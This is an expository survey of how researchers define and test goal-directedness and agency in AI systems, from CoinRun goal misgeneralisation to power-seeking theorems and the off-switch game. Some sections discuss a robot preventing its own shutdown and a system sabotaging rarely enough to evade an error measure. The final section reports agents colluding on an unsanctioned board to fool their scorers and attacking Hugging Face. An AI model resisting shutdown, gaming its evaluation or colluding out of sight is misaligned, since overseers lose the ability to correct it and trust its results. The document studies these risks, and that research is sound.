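Researchers applied the test to agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that had always trained with the coin there still ran to the end when they put the coin in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it counts as having intended to get the coin.

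Both agents were already trained, so Ward and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a change in policy, even though the network stays the same. The test can therefore be used on finished systems, but simpler systems also pass it. If a neighbour's fire warms the room, a thermostat turns the heating off, so by the same reasoning the thermostat intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent.

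They also tested the language model GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. It had therefore intended to get help to the user, under the definition. In another test, the researchers told the model to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user said the word, but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead.

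In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Because the policy changed when this outcome was guaranteed, a naive reading of the definition absurdly implies that the model had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous. The researchers meant to change one fact, but they could do so only by changing the text, which also gave the model information about the user.

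## Goals inside trained networks and language-model agents

Structural definitions of goal-directedness are based on a system's internal workings rather than its behaviour. In the basic version, a system is goal-directed if it represents an objective and uses that objective to select its actions. A thermostat arguably qualifies, because its dial position represents the set point and determines when the heater comes on. A trained neural network is harder to judge, because nobody wrote an objective into it and nobody knows in advance where one would be.

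### Learned optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a system is an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. A chess program that examines possible continuations and scores the resulting positions is an optimizer, but a thermostat isn't, because it never compares alternatives. Training is also an optimizer, because it searches through settings of a network's weights for those that do well on the training objective. The resulting network usually isn't one. For example, a network that recognises photographs can work well without searching through alternatives.

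Training could still produce a network that does search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*. Its mesa-objective may differ from the base objective used in training. Suppose a network earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so the network could learn either. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network with the second objective would head for the furniture. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is the problem of making the base objective match what the designers want.

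Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, though they don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most plants follow rules of thumb produced by evolution, but people make plans, and someone who plans a happy life without children does badly by evolution's criterion.

The requirement of search is open to objection. AlphaGo's policy network plays go well without looking ahead, and a network that had learned enough good habits could pursue a goal competently in the same way. Search is not obviously sufficient either, because a system that searched with a different objective at every step would not consistently pursue anything. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. (Whether competent behaviour implies search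 is part of the agent-like structure problem.)

The basic version avoids this difficulty, and researchers can test it. Mini and colleagues studied a maze network with eleven channels that tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect the mouse's route mainly through the position of the cheese, whether or not the network searches.

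Editing this representation only partly controls where the mouse goes. Mini and colleagues tried to send the mouse to chosen squares in mazes without cheese, and measured the average probability of each step along the direct route. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese as well.

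### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known evidence that a network can pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on comes from CoinRun, a video game in which each level has a coin at its right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to get past enemies and obstacles to the coin, which earned it 10 points and was the only source of reward. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, as distinct from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain the idea.

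An agent that ignores the coin often hits it by accident. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. One therefore cannot infer much about an agent's goal from its success rate without knowing how often an agent that ignores the coin would succeed.

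Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward. It gave high values to positions near the end of the level, with the highest just in front of the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. An agent guided by those values would have stopped at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. Structural definitions could therefore identify the wrong goal in such an agent. The critic represents something very like an objective, but it only helps to train the actor and doesn't select moves, so reading the goal from it would have given the wrong prediction.

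Under the formal definition from Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment but its path is better described as an agent's than as a device's. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, where a lower score means a better description. A path that went wrong because the policy had only memorised a route scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so the device description was slightly better. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low reward". Without that definition, it is unclear whether an agent that gets the coin in more than half of its levels meets the low-reward condition.

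More varied training can prevent the failure. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another replication, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get coins anywhere. But designers must know which features to vary, and the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In the cheese mazes, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

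### Predicting which goal an agent learns

The CoinRun experiment left open which of several possible goals training will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and others to find one object and then another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes that contained two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. These objects included one colour and two shapes that had not appeared in any agent's training.

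One might expect erratic choices in such mazes, because training never rewarded a preference between unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young tested whether each agent behaved as if every object had a score, with the probability of choosing *A* over *B* given by

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of *A* − score of *B*))).

If *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* about 73% of the time and *A* over *C* about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though nobody had specified them.

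These preferences depended on the whole history of training. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after they had learned a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Shape generally mattered more to these agents than colour. An agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines had the opposite preference, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young could predict much of their agents' behaviour from their training history using a simple model with few parameters, but the different results for shape and colour suggest that such a model needs to be fitted to each kind of agent and task.

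Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a similar failure in a language model. They first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to play two characters about equally often. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions. Since the questions differed only in their labels, the model could still answer the B questions, but it had learned to play Alice nearly every time and so refused them.

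Because the researchers built the model to fail in this way, we can't infer from the result how often such failures happen naturally. It does show that a reward can select between behaviour patterns a model already has, and that high training scores do not reveal what else comes with the selected pattern.

### Classifying a model's activations

Xu and Rivera used activations from fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models to classify the models by whether one random token, ten tokens or all tokens in each text had counted in fine-tuning. They trained a classifier to tell one-token models from all-token models on one collection of problems, then tested it on models fine-tuned on another. It still separated the two kinds and placed ten-token models between them, although it had never seen any. A second classifier, trained to distinguish ten-token from all-token models, rated one-token models as sparser than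 ten-token models. These results support the claim that sparse training leaves a recognisable trace across different problems.

Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary, and it does not establish that the trace has anything to do with goals. A sparse reward in a maze may require an agent to plan a long route, but a random token in a solution is not a distant outcome, and the model predicts it from the preceding text like any other token. Scoring fewer tokens also gives the model less feedback, so the classifier may be detecting how much fine-tuning changed the model. A better test would compare models that received equally sparse feedback on tasks that do and don't require planning. Even with such a test, Rajcic and Søgaard's objection would remain, since a classifier trained on some systems may miss others that implement the same goal differently.

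### Using abilities towards a given goal

The skill-corrected measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* has this formula:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The average height would be 15 cm with random choices and 17 cm if the model fully used its abilities, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

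The experiments used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
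| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, selecting the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without being given the heights | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues estimated how well each model would do on the first task if it used its full ability. They asked each model only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors, then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. For the other tasks, they combined the separate abilities in a similar way. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

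The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. The paper shows the scores only in plots, without exact figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. On the information-gathering and combined tasks, their scores were so close to 1 that the researchers could not be sure they fell below it. Most of the other models clearly fell short on at least some tasks. All eight models are now several generations old, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current systems.

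The models most often failed by measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings of 10.17 cm and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far smaller than the likely error. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor tower without taking any. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, so longer conversations do not fully explain the problem.

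Goal-directedness also differed from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The GPT-4 models scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, yet did no better than the others on the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

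The main weakness of the measure is its assumption that models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. A model that was equally careless on both would seem to have little ability and could still score 1. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring because it is pursuing brevity, so its low score would reflect a conflict between goals rather than a lack of goals.

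### Behaviour and internal maps in a grid

A model may also make a mistake because it represents its situation incorrectly. In their grid study, published in February 2026, Arghal and colleagues tried to detect such cases by comparing the moves of an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B with what the model seemed to represent internally. They used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, they made ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each.

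The agent mostly behaved as one would expect if it were trying to reach the goal. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Its attraction to useless keys was clearer when one of two equally short routes to the goal had such a key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of those runs.

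The researchers trained *probes*, small networks that extract information from another network's activations. One kind of probe predicted what each square of the grid contained, with about 70% accuracy, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. It located walls imprecisely but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1%, so the information is present in a fairly complicated form.

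The researchers could then work out which moves would be best if the decoded map were correct.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that would be optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
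| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes would have been good moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Their interpretation is plausible, especially in the more open grids. But the agent has only four possible moves, so some matches are probably coincidences. A comparison with randomly distorted maps would help show how many.

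The two kinds of evidence also diverge. About 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. If that map were the agent's real picture of the grid, the moves should fit it better, so the probe must have missed information that the model used. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the agent and for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. More of the moves fitted the map when they allowed several candidate squares, although a more permissive test would produce some increase anyway.

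The probe also decoded the map less accurately just before the agent acted, with accuracy falling from 75% before the model reasoned in words to 60% afterwards. Another probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, against 25% for guessing. Longer plans could be decoded only weakly. The best probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

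The evidence is weakest for the structural definition's requirement that the representation guide the agent's actions. The researchers copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, to see whether the model would move accordingly. When they did this at one layer at a time, the move never changed in 456 attempts. Copying the activations at every layer did change the move, but only when they were copied at the text of the grid or just before the answer. By contrast, changing one number in the maze network often redirected the mouse. The language model can also reread the text of the grid while it reasons, so the information that guides its move may not pass through the place where the probe found it. The probes show that the model contains information about the goal, but not that it acts on the copy they found.

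All these tests let the agent see the whole grid. When most of the grid was hidden, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and towards known dead ends. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, avoided the walls but still backtracked needlessly and entered known dead ends. Arghal and colleagues left this setting for later work because they could not tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

### Consistent and random errors

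A system that pursues the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, whereas a confused one should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They give a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its errors are inconsistent.

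The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. In most experiments, each model answered every question at least 30 times. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Part of this rise occurred because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

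Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent cannot do this with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

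Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this goes far beyond the evidence, because the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A highly capable system that made very few errors could still score near 1 if those errors were random. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The team's paper now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier abstract used "incoherence".

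*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two answers plausible, while a long one can lead to any of the possible answers. The questions themselves would then make answers more varied as reasoning got longer, whichever model was answering. The correlation would be real, but it would not show that models lose track of their goals as they think.

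At low error rates, error-incoherence barely distinguishes a model that always errs in one direction from a model that errs at random. Suppose a model answers a four-option question wrongly with probability *p*, and its wrong answer is always the same. Using squared error, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues computed, the total error is 2*p* and the squared bias is 2*p*², so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that is wrong one time in ten scores 0.90. If it instead chose at random among the three wrong answers, it would score 0.93.

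This matters for AI systems that might deliberately deceive people. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the criticism that it ignores such systems. He argued that a deceptive system's errors would count as bias because the system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is right if the system misbehaves every time it meets the same situation. But a system that sabotaged one in a hundred attempts at the same task, always for the same purpose, would have an error-incoherence of 0.99.

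## How these definitions relate to agency in AI safety

Arguments about AI risk usually concern *agents*, and agency is broader than goal-directedness. It generally also includes properties such as planning, independence and the power to act, but researchers disagree about which ones it requires. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that leading companies emphasise different properties. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither description requires the system to have its own goal.

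### Accounts of agency

In 2020, Richard Ngo listed six traits of what he called goal-directed agency. A system has *self-awareness* if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. *Planning* means considering many possible courses of action, including long ones, and *consequentialism* means choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. *Scale* is sensitivity to effects far away or far in the future. A system has *coherence* if its parts work towards a single plan, and *flexibility* if it changes the plan as circumstances change. Each trait comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none, while a GPS navigator has a little consequentialism, since it sends drivers round traffic jams.

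Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed the literature on goal-directedness and found five recurring topics, which they turned into tests for any proposed definition. One test is that a definition must not count every utility function as a goal. They also noticed that nearly all writers on AI alignment connect goal-directedness with far-sightedness, which is uncommon elsewhere.

Alan Chan and colleagues (2023) list goal-directedness as one of four characteristics that make a system more agentic. Two others are underspecification, meaning the system can achieve a goal without being told how, and directness of impact, meaning it affects the world without a person in between. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reduces agency to three "pillars", one of which is affordances, the range of actions open to a system.

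| Account | What it lists | Place of goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence, flexibility | The name for the whole set |
| Shimi, Campolo and Collman | What goals are, explainability, generalisation, far-sightedness, competence | The property to be defined |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | One of four characteristics |
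| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence, affordances, goal-directedness | One of three pillars |
| Lassiter and Bent | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence | One of five dimensions |

Whether a thermostat is goal-directed depends on the definition. For Bengio and colleagues, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. Even a classifier that gives one category twice its proper weight has a preference in this sense, so a thermostat presumably does too. It is harmless because it has almost no intelligence and can only switch a heater. By Ngo's definition, the thermostat is hardly goal-directed. "Goal-directed AI is dangerous" is therefore a much stronger claim under Bengio and colleagues' definition than under Ngo's, which already includes most of the abilities that would make a system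 dangerous.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further in separating agency from intelligence, because an incompetent system could score highly on all three of the paper's dimensions of agency. These are how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first approach fails.

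### Whether agency depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency is not a fixed property of a system. Any measurement of it, they say, is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices about how to describe the system. Adapting a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, they require four properties and argue that each depends on such a choice:

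- *Individuality*: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. If a person acts and observes through a stick, one could draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. With a neural network, one could include every layer or only the last few, and the optimal policy can change with the boundary.
- *Source of action*: the system originates what it does, as a bird does when it flaps its wings and a wall does not when a wrecking ball knocks it over. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues covers roughly this property, but its answers depend on which variables the model includes.
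- *Normativity*: the system has goals. One can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing observers that it is a rock. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness.
- *Adaptivity*: the system's inputs influence its outputs. A thermostat is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule connecting temperature and output counts.

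A system needs all four properties to be an agent, so Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they don't formally define a frame or prove the conclusion. Their claims about individual properties are weaker than the conclusion. They hold that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the frame in some cases, and that whether it is adaptive depends on the frame in many. This leaves open whether some systems are agents in every reasonable frame.

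One reply is that Abel and colleagues have weakened the definition they started from. As *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) explains, Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to draw its own boundary and, in doing so, to set the norms by which it acts. The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) explains that this requirement avoids an infinite regress, because if an outside agent had to draw the boundary, something would have to draw that agent's boundary too. The requirement works well for a bacterium, which builds and repairs its own membrane, but is less helpful for a language-model agent, whose activity doesn't settle whether the agent includes its scaffold or other copies of the same model.

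A better reply is that agency is relative to a frame, but the choice of frame is not arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Some frames for agency also predict better than others. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a frame that assigns everything a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by their predictive power, which would remove much of the arbitrariness.

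If agency were purely subjective, it would be surprising that nearly everyone counts humans as agents and rocks as non-agents. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* compares agency with the body shape of crabs, which evolved separately in several lineages. The essay suggests that people are recognising some structure in the world that is useful to recognise for many purposes. That is plausible for humans and rocks, though people agree much less about software.

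### Instrumental convergence

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would pursue them. Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation, control over one's surroundings, knowledge of them, and self-improvement as such goals. Levine observes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. For either delivery, it needs a charged battery and has to stay in the air.

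The argument applies only to a system that chooses actions for their consequences, including indirect ones, and whose possible actions include gaining resources or protecting itself. The definition based on adapting to changed consequences comes closest, provided that the system itself adapts and not just its designer or training process. A drone that adapted in this way would stop visiting the charging point if charging no longer helped it make deliveries.

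A system can meet the weaker definitions without tending to acquire resources or protect itself. A thermostat would hold its set point more reliably with a spare heater, but negative feedback gives it no tendency to get one. The robot that twitches at fixed steps maximises a utility function but does nothing to protect itself. A high MEG score shows that a goal predicts a system's behaviour in the situations observed, but not that the system would find new means to that goal. The theorems about world-models fill only part of this gap, because they don't show that a system uses the information it carries to plan.

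The goal must also be large enough to benefit from extra resources. Ngo doubts that advanced AI will necessarily have such goals. Ngo also notes that people may seek power partly because evolution gave them a direct drive for it, not because they worked out that it is useful. If so, human history is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than it seems. Even a highly agentic system might not seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

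### Power-seeking theorems

In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of the argument for optimal policies in MDPs. Suppose a robot can either let its operator switch it off or prevent this and go to one of three rooms. Each of these four end states has a different reward.

1. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the four end states.
2. In six of them, being off has the highest reward, so the optimal policy accepts shutdown.
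3. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward, so the optimal policy prevents shutdown.

Preventing shutdown is therefore the better choice under three quarters of the assignments, whatever the four rewards are. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%. The general theorem extends this counting to environments where one choice keeps more options open than another.

The result depends on attaching rewards to states. Suppose shutdown cuts the power to the robot's motors, but its controller can still send one of three commands, which have no effect. The robot can accept or prevent shutdown and then send any of the three commands, so there are six sequences of actions. If rewards attach to these sequences instead of the end states, being switched off no longer reduces the number of options. Three of the six sequences begin by accepting shutdown, so only half of the possible reward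 assignments favour preventing it.

One argument holds that an agent that avoids exploitation will maximise a utility function, and that maximising a utility function will lead it to seek power. By the triviality argument, the utility function in the first step may be over histories, while the power-seeking theorem needs one over states. Each step may be sound for its own kind of utility function, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further reason to expect the agent to have goals about the state of the world. Training on results may provide that reason.

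A system's reward can similarly differ from its goal. Bengio and colleagues cite a proof that the best strategy for maximising reward, where feasible, is for a system to take control of its reward mechanism and preserve itself. The proof applies to systems whose goal is reward, but Levine warns that a system trained by reinforcement learning often doesn't adopt reward as its goal, especially when conditions change. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun ignored its only source of reward, so the proof doesn't apply to it. It might still gather resources for some other goal, but showing that would require a separate argument.

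In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that a decision-maker need not be optimal if it is retargetable in the right way. For every parameter setting that leads it to accept shutdown, several rearrangements of that setting must lead it to one of the other outcomes. A robot that picks any good-enough room would qualify. A thermostat can be retargeted in the ordinary sense by turning its dial, but every setting uses the same heater and none leads it to guard its power supply.

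Both theorems count possible goals or parameter settings. This count does not give the probability that a trained system will seek power, because developers choose rewards deliberately and training favours some goals over others. Estimating that probability would require knowing which goals training tends to produce, which experiments on goal misgeneralisation have only begun to show.

### Resistance to shutdown

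A system can resist shutdown without reasoning about its goals. Many servers run a watchdog, a small program that restarts another program whenever it stops, even if an operator stopped it by hand. This behavior fits the negative-feedback definition, and the operator can easily prevent it by switching off the watchdog first, since the watchdog has no way to respond.

The worrying case is a system that predicts that shutdown would prevent something it is trying to achieve, and looks for ways to avoid it. Formal treatments usually assume that the system has beliefs and maximises utility. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. For example, the robot might think that its planned action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while the human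 knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once has expected utility 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off has utility 0.
- Waiting has expected utility 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful.

The robot therefore leaves the switch alone. If it becomes certain that the action is worth 10, waiting is worth no more than acting. If it also expects the human to stop a good action one time in ten, waiting is worth only 9, so the robot does better by acting without permission. The robot thus accepts shutdown because it is uncertain about what the human wants and trusts the human's judgement.

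The game applies to systems that weigh expected utilities in this way. It gives little reason to expect a language-model agent to accept shutdown just because its answers express uncertainty, since the agent can appear cautious without making such a calculation.

The dispute about complete preferences also matters for shutdown. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, while keeping ordinary preferences among outcomes with the same shutdown time. Such an agent would have preferential gaps, which the completeness axiom rules out. If money pumps forced every capable agent to have complete preferences, this proposal could not work.

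### Building systems that are not agents

Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires all three of their pillars, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed *Scientist AI* has no goals and very limited affordances. One component generates causal theories to explain data, and another uses these theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability for each question according to those theories, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world.

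That last step concerns the training objective, but the proposal's safety depends on the network that training produces. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would only approximate the best solution, and they propose further safeguards. A causal test could check for the goal-directedness they fear. Testers could ask the network for the probability that a candidate will win an election, keep the evidence the same, and vary what would happen if someone published the answer. An answer that changed with its consequences would be a sign of goal-directedness. However, a published forecast can change the result and so the correct probability. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence.

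Even a perfect Scientist AI could become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and report the result. The user and the AI would then form a feedback loop that could meet most of the definitions of goal-directedness, although the AI itself would still only answer questions. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose using another instance of the system to block dangerous answers, and they accept that laws would also be necessary.

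In 2019 Eric Drexler made a different case against the assumption that advanced AI must be an agent. He argued that AI could match or exceed human ability at every task through a large collection of services, such as translating texts, designing chips or writing software. Each service would do a bounded job with bounded resources. Services would also develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any single system having long-term goals of its own.

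Drexler's argument allows services to have goals in some senses. A chip-design service might search through millions of layouts for the fastest, which would make it an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. The services lack something closer to Ngo's scale and coherence, since no plan extends beyond a single job and the jobs share no common aim. A definition that classified every optimizer as a dangerous agent would miss this distinction.

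The obvious economic objection to Drexler's services is that an assistant that can take over a whole project is worth more than a set of tools that someone has to coordinate. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents by 2025. This counts against Drexler's services as a forecast, but not as a proposal for what people should build. A more technical worry is that services could combine into a system with a goal that none of them has alone.

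### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how large a project an AI system can take on is its *time horizon*, the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from METR, which evaluates AI systems. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

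The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

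As Levine notes, the time horizon tracks agency through success on tasks, without defining a goal or a belief. It would therefore be the same for a network that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner, as long as the cheese is always in the corner. A short horizon also doesn't show that a system lacks goals, because the system may be pursuing them with little skill. The measure is still relevant to the risk arguments, because the benefits of gathering resources or avoiding shutdown take time to appear, and they are of little use to a system that loses track of its task after five minutes. But it measures something closer to Bengio and colleagues' pillar of intelligence than to their pillar of goal-directedness.

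Success on a test can also mislead if the system has found a way to fool the scorer. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents were trying to fool their scorers.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had given each agent an exercise from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve. These agents shared the objective of finding a general way to get the scorer to pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers.

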